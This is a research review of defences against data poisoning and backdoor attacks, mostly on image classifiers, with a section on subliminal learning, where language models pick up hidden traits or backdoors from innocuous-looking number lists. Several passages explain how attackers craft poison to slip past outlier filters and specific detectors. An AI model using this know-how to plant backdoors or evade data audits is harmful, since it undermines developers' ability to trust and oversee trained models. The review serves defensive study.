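Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, get by with 22 verified examples on CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each class and two known to be poisoned. They train a feature extractor on a different collection, CIFAR-100, so that the suspect data cannot influence it. Each suspect image then gets a weighted vote of the verified examples:

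g(i) = Σ_j exp(τ · sim(i, j)) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ · sim(i, j))

g_j is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, sim is the similarity of two images in feature space, and τ controls how much the closest examples dominate. The method removes any image that scores at least 0.5. With τ = 13, an image that has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones scores about 0.95. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.6, it would score about 0.27.

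Han and colleagues tested the method on clean-label attacks that aim to change the model's answer for one chosen picture. In one typical setting with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, the average results were:

| Method | Images removed | Poisoned images among them |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 897 | 480 |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 |

EPIC, which removes examples that are isolated in their effect on the model's parameters, did worse than chance as a detector. Removing 20,174 images at random would have caught about 200 of the poisoned ones. SAGE did much better than the other methods, but unlike them it used poisoned examples that had already been found to search for the rest. If none has been found yet, every g_j is 0, so every image scores 0 and SAGE removes nothing. It also did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisoned images.

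The choice of clean examples also matters. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead of taking the same number from each class, the method wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 images. An image from a class with no verified clean example may resemble a verified poisoned one more than anything else in the set.

### Where trusted examples come from

A defender who wants a reference set often has to take it from the suspect data. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, the chance that 100 randomly chosen examples are all clean is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The chance falls to 5% for 300 examples, the number SCR uses on CIFAR-10.

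Han and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Yi Zeng and colleagues in which five defences that use reference sets collapsed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. One did worse than chance after a single poisoned image entered a set of 100. Inspecting images by eye offers little protection against faint changes. In the same work, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. At that miss rate, inspectors checking a reference set of 300 images, three of them poisoned, would usually leave two or three of the poisoned images in place.

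Zeng and colleagues built Meta-Sift to select a clean reference set from suspect data. A model trained only on clean examples predicts the labels of poisoned ones badly, so Meta-Sift searches for a subset that trains a model to do badly on the remaining examples. It only has to find some examples that are almost certainly clean, which is easier than sorting the whole dataset. Han and colleagues used the ranking in reverse, removing the 1,000 images at the bottom, so the poor figure in the table is little evidence of how well Meta-Sift works for its intended use. The method still assumes that a clean model will mispredict the labels of poisoned examples, and it may select poisoned examples that resemble clean ones too closely for this to hold.

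Another approach builds the reference set from the strongest suspects. For collections of captioned images, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, pick the pairs whose captions fit their images worst. They then look for other captions similar to those, because an attacker's captions tend to be alike. In tests with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, a cut-off loose enough to catch every poisoned pair also flagged 5.8% of the clean ones on average. However, the first step picks a fixed number of pairs, so in a clean collection it would treat badly captioned but untampered images as poisoned examples.

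Records of where data came from can help avoid this circularity. A hospital could have its own radiologists label X-rays from its own machines and store those images separately from purchased data. But if the hospital's scans look different from its suppliers' because they come from different machines, a detector may mistake the difference for tampering.

### Detection rates across attacks

*RPP* includes a comparison of 13 detectors against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Three of the attacks show how uneven the results are. BadNets adds a small, conspicuous pattern and a false label. SIG and Narcissus are clean-label attacks. SIG adds regular stripes to images of the target class, while Narcissus adds a pattern that an algorithm has adjusted until networks strongly associate it with that class. Each entry gives the catch rate and then the false-alarm rate, in per cent, for a version of the dataset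 in which one class is twice as large as most of the others:

| Detector | BadNets | SIG | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 55.6 / 1.2 | 62.1 / 25.2 | 8.3 / 7.7 |
| Activation clustering | 56.1 / 16.1 | 66.7 / 16.3 | 3.6 / 21.6 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 23.6 / 2.6 | 10.9 / 3.2 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| Confusion training | 75.1 / 12.6 | 90.1 / 37.6 | 10.6 / 16.3 |
| STRIP | 90.2 / 18.9 | 88.6 / 30.7 | 0.0 / 0.8 |
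| ASSET | 53.3 / 31.4 | 62.2 / 36.4 | 89.0 / 6.2 |
| RPP | 96.7 / 3.2 | 93.0 / 4.7 | 95.6 / 16.9 |

STRIP blends other pictures into an image and flags the image if the model's prediction stays the same. It caught 90.2% of the poisoned examples in the BadNets attack but none in the Narcissus attack. Narcissus examples are correctly labelled, but that can't fully explain the failure, since SIG's are too and STRIP caught 88.6% of them. The difference is probably that blending obscures the Narcissus pattern but leaves SIG's stripes recognisable. ASSET, which trains a model to respond differently to trusted and suspect data, showed the opposite pattern of results and did best against Narcissus. A developer who tested the two detectors only against BadNets would have wrongly expected STRIP to do better than ASSET against Narcissus.

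Yang and colleagues found an even larger contrast for PSBD, which randomly switches off parts of a network and measures how the predictions shift. On CIFAR-10 it caught every poisoned example in a BadNets attack but only 2.6% in a SIG attack. It caught 0.2% in BAAT, another clean-label attack, which uses a natural attribute of the picture as its trigger. Detection can also fail on attacks with false labels. In the same tests, confusion training caught 95% of the BadNets examples but none from BPP, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image.

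Detectors generally do worse when some classes are much larger than others, as in medicine, where healthy scans normally far outnumber diseased ones. *RPP* repeats its comparison of detectors on a dataset in which one class is 100 times as large as most of the others. STRIP's catch rate for BadNets drops from 90% to 50%, and anti-backdoor learning's drops from 24% to zero. The RPP method catches every BadNets example but only 67% of the Narcissus ones, down from 96%. Methods that rely on the average or spread of a class can't estimate it well when the class has only a few dozen examples.

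The base-rate problem affects searches for individual poisoned images as well as verdicts on whole datasets. At its rates for BadNets, RPP would flag about 484 poisoned images and 1,584 clean ones in a dataset of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. That may be acceptable if the defender deletes every flagged image, but it is a lot of work if radiologists have to examine each one.

Detection rates also vary between papers. Confusion training caught 77% of the poisoned examples in the *RPP* comparison's version of an attack called Adap-Blend, but none in Yang and colleagues' version. The two groups used different settings, so both figures could be right. In both papers the new detector ranks at or near the top, as usually happens when a detector's developers choose the attacks and settings. Differences of a few points between detectors therefore mean little, but a drop from 90% to zero within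 one comparison is hard to attribute to settings.

### How attackers have responded

In a paper first released in 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested filters that remove outliers. Earlier attacks had mostly ignored such filters and often failed against them. The researchers treated the filter's rule as a constraint and searched for the most damaging examples that would still pass. They also placed poisoned examples close together to get past filters based on nearest neighbours. A lone example far from its class has neighbours with other labels, but an example in a tight group of 30 with the same false label shares that label with its 20 nearest neighbours, so its disagreement score is 0. Their attacks also got past filters based on training loss and on the directions of greatest variation. With 3% of the training data poisoned, a spam filter's error rate rose from 3% to 24%. The classifiers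 were simple linear models, so the figures may not carry over to deep networks, but the method of attack applies to any filter whose rule the attacker knows.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues challenged the assumption that poisoned and clean examples separate in feature space. They argued that the separation is a side effect of most attacks, which lead the model to rely entirely on the trigger and so represent triggered images differently from clean ones. Their attacks add some images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The model then has to combine the trigger with ordinary features, so the poisoned images end up among the clean ones. Weaker triggers in the training data strengthen the effect, and the attacker uses the full trigger after training.

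*RPP* includes two of these attacks in its comparison. Spectral signatures caught 12% of the poisoned examples in one and 16% in the other, down from 56% for BadNets. Activation clustering fell from 56% to about 21% for both. Detectors that use other evidence did much better. RPP caught about 87% of the poisoned examples in each attack, and SCR caught at least 98% in three tests of Adap-Blend. The poisoned examples lacked the property that the older methods look for, but they still differed from clean ones in other ways. However, Qi and colleagues designed these attacks to defeat the older methods, and an attacker who knows about RPP or SCR would design a different attack.

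*RPP* reports two such attempts. In one, the attacker uses a trigger too faint to produce very stable predictions. Such a trigger rarely works with few poisoned examples, so the attacker must poison 10% of the training data to keep the success rate above 90%. RPP caught 99.7% of these examples when all classes were the same size, but only 46.5% when one class was 200 times as large as most of the others. In the other attempt, the attacker leaves the correct labels on a fifth of the poisoned images and adds noise to their triggers. This reduced the catch rate to 90% with equal classes and to about 60% with the same imbalance.

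Han and colleagues describe, but have not tested, a way to attack their own method, SAGE. SAGE finds poisoned examples by their resemblance to two that somebody has already identified, so an attacker could make the examples as different from each other as possible. Each example would probably then contribute less to the attack, so the attacker would need more of them, though how many more is unknown.

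## Can tampering always be told apart from ordinary data?

Every detector described so far depends on an assumption about how tampered examples differ from clean ones, and attackers have responded by removing that difference. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no detector can work without such an assumption, because a trigger can be the same kind of pattern that a classifier is supposed to learn.

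### Triggers that are ordinary features

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A detector receives only the finished dataset, meaning the inputs and their labels.
2. A classifier learns patterns that go with a label, as whiskers go with "cat". A trigger is also a pattern that goes with a label.
3. Nobody can describe ordinary photographs precisely enough to say which of these patterns honest collection would produce.
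4. An attacker can therefore pick a trigger that might have turned up in honestly collected data.
5. Given the same dataset, a detector reaches the same verdict whether the person who made it was honest or not.
6. So a detector can separate the two cases only by relying on an assumption about the clean data or about the attack.

Statisticians have long had methods for finding planted values in a set of measurements, with proofs that they work, but the proofs assume that the genuine values follow a known distribution. If adult heights follow a bell curve, thirty people of 2.4 metres in a sample of a thousand can't all be genuine. No comparable distribution is yet known for photographs, though this could gradually change as models of natural images improve.

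Khaddaj and colleagues tested the fourth step on ImageNet. They generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto some of the training photographs of cats without changing the labels. The resulting classifier was more likely to label a photograph of something else "cat" when they added a hat to it.

By the definition of training data integrity, a detector should flag the cats in hats, because somebody altered the photographs without authority. But much the same photographs could come from a website about pet costumes without any tampering, and flagging those would be a false alarm. A detector given only pictures and labels has no basis for treating the two sets differently. Khaddaj and colleagues concede that the pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, so a check for pasted edges might have caught them, but that check would fail if an attacker photographed real cats wearing hats.

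A tennis ball can fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier even though nobody has tampered with the training data. Similarly, adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture of something else makes a model more likely to predict "deer". Someone who pastes a tennis ball into a picture can steer the ImageNet classifier much as if they had planted a backdoor. But a tampering detector that flagged ImageNet's tennis-ball photographs would be wrong, and deleting them would remove a whole class.

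A warning would help a developer decide whether the classifier is safe to use, but would mislead one deciding whether a supplier is honest. Natural triggers have a drawback for attackers, who can't choose the classifier's answer, since a tennis ball produces only "tennis ball" and antlers produce only "deer".

### What existing defences assume

If every detector needs an assumption, detectors are best compared by their assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues find four kinds of assumption in published defences, and a way each can fail.

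Spectral signatures and other feature-space detectors assume that poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones, but Qi and colleagues' attacks prevent this separation. Other defences make assumptions about the trigger, most often that it is small. A pasted hat breaks this assumption because it covers a large part of the picture, and it escapes attention because it is an ordinary object.

Some defences instead examine how training on the examples affects the model. Charles Jin and colleagues assumed in 2021 that training on poisoned examples does not help a model classify clean ones. This is plausible for images of trucks labelled "deer". It can fail for clean-label attacks, because training on a slightly altered image of a deer that is still labelled "deer" may help the model recognise deer in clean images.

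The remaining assumption is that every feature that matters occurs in more clean examples than the attacker can change. If so, a classifier can rely on these common features alone, and its designers can prove that no attack within that limit will succeed. In real datasets, however, many useful features are rare. A collection may include only a handful of photographs of an unusual dog breed, and a classifier that ignores features this rare will misclassify that breed. Such proofs therefore cover only attacks that change a small number of examples, unless the developer accepts a less accurate classifier.

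### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". To measure its strength, they consider many models trained on random parts of the dataset:

g(k) = average margin on examples with the feature, for models that trained on exactly k other examples with it

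s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

As before, the margin is the recorded label's lead over its closest rival. Suppose models trained with 300 triggered images have an average margin of 1.50 on other triggered images, and models trained with 301 have 1.52. The trigger's strength at 300 is then 0.02. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more photograph of it raises the margin on the others a lot, while grass is a weak feature because one more photograph containing it makes little difference.

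The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of examples. It is appealing because an attacker can't easily violate it and still have a working backdoor. Let g(k) measure how well models trained with k poisoned examples give triggered images the attacker's label. Without poisoned examples, models do this badly, so g(0) is low. If the backdoor works, g is high once all the poisoned examples are included, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. And if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

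The detection algorithm has four steps:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the dataset, and record every network's margin on every example.
2. For each example z, fit a weight w(z, i) to every training example i, so that adding up the weights of the examples in a network's training half predicts its margin on z. A large weight means that training on i helps with z.
3. Search for a group G of examples that help each other much more than the rest of the dataset helps them, by maximising

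   score(G) = Σ over z in G of [average w(z, i) for i in G − average w(z, i) for i outside G]

4. Delete the examples that appear most often in the best groups.

The third step is too hard to carry out exactly. Even a simplified version took commercial software several days, and the defender doesn't know how large the group should be. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore tried several sizes, starting from 1,000 random groups for each and swapping examples in and out as long as the score rose. They prove that the exact search would find precisely the poisoned examples if the trigger is strong enough and the fitted weights are accurate enough, but the proof doesn't cover the approximate search they ran.

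They tested it on eight backdoor attacks against CIFAR-10, half with false labels and half with correct ones. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 for six attacks, and 0.80 and 0.74 for the other two. They then deleted the top-scoring 10% of the data (20% in one case) and retrained. Without a defence, the trigger cut accuracy to as little as 10.7%. After retraining, accuracy on triggered images was within a point of clean accuracy for all eight attacks, although clean accuracy was 1.6 to 3.3 points lower than before. Jin and colleagues' method did about as well on six attacks and reduced clean accuracy less, but against two clean-label attacks it left accuracy on triggered images at 82% and 71%.

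The algorithm failed on one attack that poisoned 5% of the images. Each random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the backdoor already worked so well that one more made almost no difference, so the trigger's strength was close to zero. Even when Khaddaj and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to calculate that strength, the AUROC was only 0.61. The argument for the assumption implies that the backdoor's effectiveness rises steeply at some number of poisoned images, but not necessarily at the number where the algorithm measures it. When the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead, the trigger's strength increased and the AUROC rose to 0.99. A defender who didn't know which images were poisoned would have to try several subset sizes, each requiring another huge round of training.

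The lowest score, 0.74, had a different cause from the other attacks' scores. For this attack, the trigger's strength, calculated with the same inside knowledge, gave an AUROC of 0.98, so the assumption held and the approximate search was probably the problem.

The method also cannot determine whether anyone tampered with the data. Every dataset has a strongest feature, so on untouched data the search would still return a group of examples, perhaps the photographs of some distinctive object. It identifies the pattern with the most control over the model's predictions, which may matter more to a developer than who put it there. The test triggers were small artificial marks such as a 3-by-3-pixel black square, so the results don't show whether the method would find the hats.

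### Detection as a hypothesis test

The hats show that one particular attack can resemble honest data. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a more general limit. In their set-up, a coin toss decides whether a dataset of N records is clean or backdoored. Clean records come from a distribution P₀. In a backdoored dataset, each record comes instead from the attacker's distribution P_b with probability γ. The detector has to say which kind of dataset it received:

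error = ½ · P(flags a clean dataset) + ½ · P(passes a backdoored one)

Guessing gives an error of ½. To achieve an error of α, a detector must reach that error for every permitted pair of distributions, since the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. Pichler and colleagues permit only pairs that are far apart, which ought to favour the defender. For each pair, some set of records must have probabilities under P₀ and P_b that differ by at least 1 − β, and in their examples β is 0.001.

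What the defender can achieve depends on what the defender knows:

| What the defender has | Can one detector handle every permitted attack? |
|---|---|
| The trained model and some clean examples | No, if the range of possible records is large |
| The dataset and some clean examples | No, under the same condition |
| The dataset and an exact description of clean data | No, under the same condition |
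| The dataset and exact descriptions of clean and poisoned data | Yes, if the dataset contains enough poisoned records |

The third row is the surprising one, because no real defender has an exact description of clean data. The proof imagines K possible records, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks M of them at random and draws poisoned records only from that list. Anyone who had the list could tell the distributions apart easily, since clean records rarely fall on it. Without the list, the only clue is that draws from a shorter list repeat more often. When M is much larger than N², there will probably be no such repeats, and the dataset looks exactly like a clean one. For some choice of list, the error is then at least

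½ · exp(−N² / (M − N))

With a trillion possible records, a secret list of a billion and a dataset of 1,000, this comes to 49.95%. If there are infinitely many possible records, then for every detector there is some attack against which it does no better than chance.

For finite ranges, the theorem gives a minimum dataset size. To reduce the error to 10%, a defender would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images in CIFAR-10 format, or 10¹¹⁶ black-and-white images of digits. The minimum is about a billion records for Adult, a table of census data, and about ten for Iris, a small table of flower measurements.

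Reaching the minimum size doesn't guarantee success. A second theorem gives a much larger size that does. By its formula, a table with ten possible records, 10% of them poisoned, needs about 26,500 entries for a 10% error. With the same share poisoned, Iris, which has about two million possible records, would need more than 4,000 trillion entries.

These numbers make detection look more hopeless than it is. The proof treats every possible image as equally likely, so nearly all of its "clean" images are random noise, whereas real photographs have a great deal of structure that a detector can use. The proof also doesn't require the backdoor to work. When the secret list is long enough to escape notice, a classifier trained on the poisoned data will on average treat a new record from the list just as a clean classifier would, so the attacker gains almost nothing. The theorem rules out a detector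 that notices every large change of distribution. That is a stronger demand than noticing every backdoor that works. (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues did construct working backdoors in 2022 that are provably hard to detect, but they hid them in trained models rather than in datasets.)

Pichler and colleagues also give a small example in which the attack does change the classifier. The data are two groups of points in a plane, one for each class. The detector projects each point and its label onto a fixed direction, which gives a single number, and checks whether these numbers follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knows the direction reverses the labels of about half of 150 points and moves the points so that the numbers still follow that curve. The classifier's boundary shifts, but the detector finds nothing unusual. A test along another direction might well have caught the attack.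 The example supports their practical conclusion that designers should assume the attacker knows the detection method and should state which attacks the detector is meant to catch.

A defender who knows the exact distributions of clean and backdoored data can do much better. The best test is to choose the distribution under which the dataset is more probable. Suppose that clean and backdoored datasets are equally likely, that each record in a backdoored dataset independently has a 1% chance of being poisoned, and that clean data never contain such records. With 500 records, the defender is wrong only when a backdoored dataset happens to contain no poisoned records, which has a probability of ½ · 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

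Partial knowledge can also be enough if the defender can limit the possible distributions to a family in which clean examples can teach a detector what doesn't belong. With enough clean examples, that detector does almost as well as one that knows both the clean and the tampered distributions. This helps explain how detectors can catch nearly every BadNets image and still have no general guarantee. Pichler and colleagues add that almost all published defences report results only for backdoored models, which leaves out false alarms, one of the two kinds of error.

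### Data that look harmless one example at a time

An inspector could notice the hat in a training image of a cat in a hat, but some data carries no such visible sign. In subliminal learning, a model called the teacher can pass a trait to another model, the student, when developers train the student to imitate the teacher's outputs. No single example needs to contain anything that reveals the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

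*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiment with language models. In that experiment, researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The lists didn't mention cats, but a student model trained on them sometimes began to favour cats too.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a publicly available model. The model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers before training, 2.9% after training on numbers from a neutral teacher, and 91.1% after training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher.

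The effect also occurs in a simple classifier. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, using a network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. A teacher was trained to recognise handwritten digits by correcting only the digit outputs. The extra outputs changed as well, because they share the network's inner layers with the digit outputs.

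They then trained a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. The student had the same starting parameters as the teacher. Its training included no digits or digit labels, but over 100 repetitions it classified an average of 55.3% of test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

The mathematics of one small training step shows how this can happen. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ_T the teacher's final ones, and let J describe how the extra outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The student's first step is approximately

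step = η · Jᵀ J (θ_T − θ₀)

where η is the step size. To see whether the step leads towards the teacher, multiply it by the direction from the start to the teacher:

step · (θ_T − θ₀) = η ‖J(θ_T − θ₀)‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so imitating the extra outputs never moves the student away from the teacher's parameters, and usually moves it closer. The teacher uses those same parameters to recognise digits. If the student starts from different random parameters, most of the gap between it and the teacher comes from their different starting points, so closing part of that gap teaches the student little about digits. In Li and colleagues' version of the experiment, students reached 75.2% accuracy when they shared the teacher's starting parameters and 9.5% when they didn't.

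Training takes many steps, so Kitkana and Arora checked whether the effect lasted. On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When they removed this small component from the updates, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the component caused the effect, but they needed labelled digits to calculate what to remove, so a defender who doesn't know which trait to look for can't do the same.

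Subliminal learning raises the same problem as the hats. Suppose a developer trains a model on numbers from a teacher model that happens to have an odd preference. Nobody has tampered with anything. If an attacker supplied the numbers and chose the teacher for that preference, the dataset would be poisoned, even though the numbers could be identical. The trait passed on can also be harmful. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which student models acquired backdoors this way.

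A whole dataset may contain a clue that single examples lack. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. Small Pythia students trained on the new lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. A defender with lists from an unbiased copy of the teacher could compare the frequencies, but a difference wouldn't show what the student would learn.

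How much the order of the numbers matters seems to depend on the model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers in each response destroyed the effect in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. Tang and colleagues suggest no single explanation for why their results differed, but their models had not been trained to follow instructions, unlike those in the earlier tests.

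Researchers also disagree about how similar the teacher and student models must be. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data and designs, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by retraining all of a model's parameters, which counts against the claim in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA, a way of training small adapters.

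### Attackers with limited powers

Real attackers are weaker than the one in Pichler and colleagues' theorem, who can draw poisoned records from any distribution far enough from the clean one. A spammer can't rewrite other people's mail, and a clinic that supplies 5% of a hospital's X-rays can't alter the rest. Many attackers also reuse published methods without studying the victim's detector. These limits help explain why imperfect detectors are still worth running.

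But a limit on the attacker is itself an assumption about the attack, so it is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' conclusion. The defender needs some evidence that the limit is real. Limited access doesn't rule out the hard cases either. To add cats with pasted-on hats to the training data, an attacker needs only an image editor and a way to contribute photographs, and a large network has enough spare capacity to learn the hats along with everything else. A natural trigger requires no access to the training data.

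### What records of origin add

A more damaging objection is that defenders often have information besides the examples themselves, which contradicts the first step of the argument. If ImageNet's publisher had recorded a hash of each photograph when collecting it, the cats with pasted hats would fail a hash check and the pet-costume photographs would pass. Records can therefore distinguish two datasets that every detector rates as equally plausible. The argument fails for any tampering that happens after the hashes are recorded.

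Provenance checks don't help when the attacker supplies the data. Photographs of real cats in real hats would have matching hashes, correct labels and an accurate custody record. The record might still show that one contributor sent all the photographs with hats, which would be a reason to look more closely, unless the attacker used many accounts. In the tennis ball example, the records would correctly show that nobody had tampered with ImageNet, but the classifier would be just as easy to fool.

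With subliminal learning, a record that names the teacher is useful because the examples may not reveal which model produced them. A developer could use the record to refuse data from a model that nobody has examined, or to avoid training a student on data from a teacher that shares its starting parameters. But the record wouldn't show that the teacher has a hidden preference, so somebody would have to test the teacher too. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that filters could not reliably remove a related kind of poisoning, even when the defender knew how the data had been made. It recommends combining records of origin with audits of the whole dataset and the trained model.

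## Does removing suspect examples give a safer classifier?

The usual response to suspect examples is filtering, which means deleting them and training the final model on the rest. This doesn't guarantee a safe model. A filter that removes 90% of 1,500 poisoned examples leaves 150 in the data, which may be enough for the attack to work. A filter that removes all 1,500 may also delete so many clean examples that the model becomes less accurate. The only way to know whether filtering worked is to retrain the model on the filtered data and measure clean accuracy and attack success again. Researchers often skip this step and compare detectors by AUROC instead.

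### How AUROC can mislead

AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but a filter deletes only the top of it. Suppose a dataset has 1,500 poisoned and 48,500 clean examples, and the developer plans to delete the 3,000 most suspicious. Detector A puts 1,000 poisoned examples at the very top and scatters the other 500 at random. Detector B puts 3,000 clean examples first and all 1,500 poisoned ones directly after them. Their scores are:

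AUROC of A = (1,000 · 1 + 500 · 0.5) / 1,500 = 0.83

AUROC of B = 45,500 / 48,500 = 0.94

B has the higher AUROC because it ranks each poisoned example above 45,500 clean ones. But deleting B's top 3,000 examples removes no poisoned ones, while deleting A's top 3,000 removes about 1,020.

Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking, which makes it a better guide to filtering, although it still doesn't measure the retrained model. To calculate it, a researcher goes down the list, notes at each poisoned example what share of the examples so far are poisoned, and averages those shares. A scores about 0.70 and B about 0.19.

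### Retraining after each filter

In an October 2026 preprint, Dey and Islam retrained the model after filtering, using the same training recipe every time. They used FLIP with 1,500 false labels, or 3% of CIFAR-10's training labels. The classifier was a ResNet-32, a small image network, and the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture.

Changing the feature space had raised the nearest-neighbour test's AUROC for dogs relabelled as cats from 0.546 to 0.967 with DINOv2 and 0.995 with the clean-label control. The last two figures look almost equally good, but average precision was only 0.35 with DINOv2 and 0.86 with the control. (It was 0.05 on the poisoned model's features.)

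DINOv2 features don't improve every detector. Activation clustering relies on poisoned images forming a separate group in the model's features, which happens when the model learns the trigger. DINOv2 had never learned the trigger. Within the target class, the AUROC of activation clustering fell from 0.903 with the poisoned model's features to 0.122 with DINOv2's.

Dey and Islam then compared two filters. One was SPECTRE, which the researchers who introduced FLIP had recommended against it. The other was the trimmed prototype test on DINOv2 features. The averages over three training runs, with accuracy and attack success in per cent, were:

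| Labels attacked | Filter | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47 | 99.73 |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94 | 0.97 |
| Truck to deer | Prototype test | 2,981 | 92.23 | 0.20 |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33 | 94.67 |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12 | 51.30 |
| Dog to cat | Prototype test | 2,728 | 91.88 | 24.30 |

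The clean model was 92.57% accurate, and the trigger worked on it 0.1% of the time for trucks and 6.1% of the time for dogs. Compared with that model, the prototype filter undid almost all the damage for trucks. For dogs, it restored most of the lost accuracy, but the trigger still worked four times as often as on the clean model.

SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, or 10,000 images in total. Only 1,500 labels were false, so at least 8,500 of the deleted images were correctly labelled. To find 90% of the false labels on trucks and deer, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, while the prototype test had to delete only 69. On dogs and cats, the prototype test had to delete 2,082 to find 90%, while SPECTRE found only 85% even after deleting half of every class. When the researchers specified which class to search, SPECTRE found 83% and deleted 1,739 correctly labelled images.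 Many of its mistaken deletions therefore came from having to search every class.

Searching with DINOv2 also took less computing. SPECTRE needs a model trained on the suspect data before it can score examples, so filtering and retraining take two full training runs. Extracting DINOv2's features took about 8% as long as one training run, and the developer has to do it only once per dataset.

### A better score with worse protection

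To compare detectors fairly, Dey and Islam also had several of them delete the same number of images. All of them used DINOv2 features. For dogs and cats, with 2,728 deletions each, three of the results were:

| Detector | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour test | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6 |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3 |
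| Trimmed prototype test | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7 |

The detector with the lowest AUROC gave the best protection. Confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC, but the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often with it. The nearest-neighbour test caught about 68% of the false labels, and the 485 or so it missed were enough to keep the backdoor working more than half the time.

Average precision identifies the best of these three detectors but not the order of the other two, which have almost the same average precision but differ by 14 points in attack success. Dey and Islam also report smaller reversals. For example, a variant of the neighbour test scored better on both measures but left 56.9% attack success instead of 53.6%. That difference could be chance, because repeated runs with the prototype filter varied by about 2.5 points. The gap of over 40 points between confident learning and the prototype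 test is far too large to be chance.

To find out why filtering worked so much better on trucks than on dogs, Dey and Islam counted the dog photographs that an attacker could relabel "cat" without most of the nearest neighbours having a different label. There were 265, compared with 82 for cats relabelled "dog", 72 for cars relabelled "truck", and none for trucks relabelled "deer". After filtering, attack success was between 24.3% and 24.6% for the first three pairs and 0.2% for the last. The result seemed to depend on whether any such photographs existed, but not on how many there were. The evidence for the zero case is thin, because the researchers trained models for only one of the 29 pairs, out of 90, that have a count of zero. A developer couldn't use the count to screen a suspect dataset, because calculating it requires the correct labels.

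### An attacker who knows the filter

The detectors' ranking reversed when Dey and Islam gave the attacker the detector's features and scoring code. The attacker chose the labels that would help the backdoor most, but only from those that scored below the detector's cut-off. For dogs and cats, the prototype test caught 1.4% of the false labels chosen to evade it, while the neighbour test caught 58.5% of the same labels. With equally strict cut-offs, the attacker could find only 5 false labels that would get past the neighbour test, compared with 579 for the prototype test.

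A developer might respond by switching to a detector that the attacker didn't plan for. Dey and Islam tried this, deleting 5% of the data each time. When false labels were chosen to evade the prototype test, that test caught 28.4% of them and the neighbour test caught 45.0%. After retraining, attack success was 24.2% with the prototype test and 22.2% with the neighbour test, a difference that could be chance. Catching 1.6 times as many false labels had made the model little or no safer, which Dey and Islam call saturation. When false labels were chosen to evade the neighbour test, switching to the prototype test raised attack success slightly, from 13.8% to 15.8%.

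In these tests, filtering reduced attack success by only 4 to 5 percentage points. Even before filtering, an attacker who took the detector into account succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for one who ignored it. Most of the protection came from the attacker having to choose less effective labels. A stronger attacker might lose less effectiveness, because this one could choose which images to relabel but not their new labels, and didn't redesign the attack around the filter.

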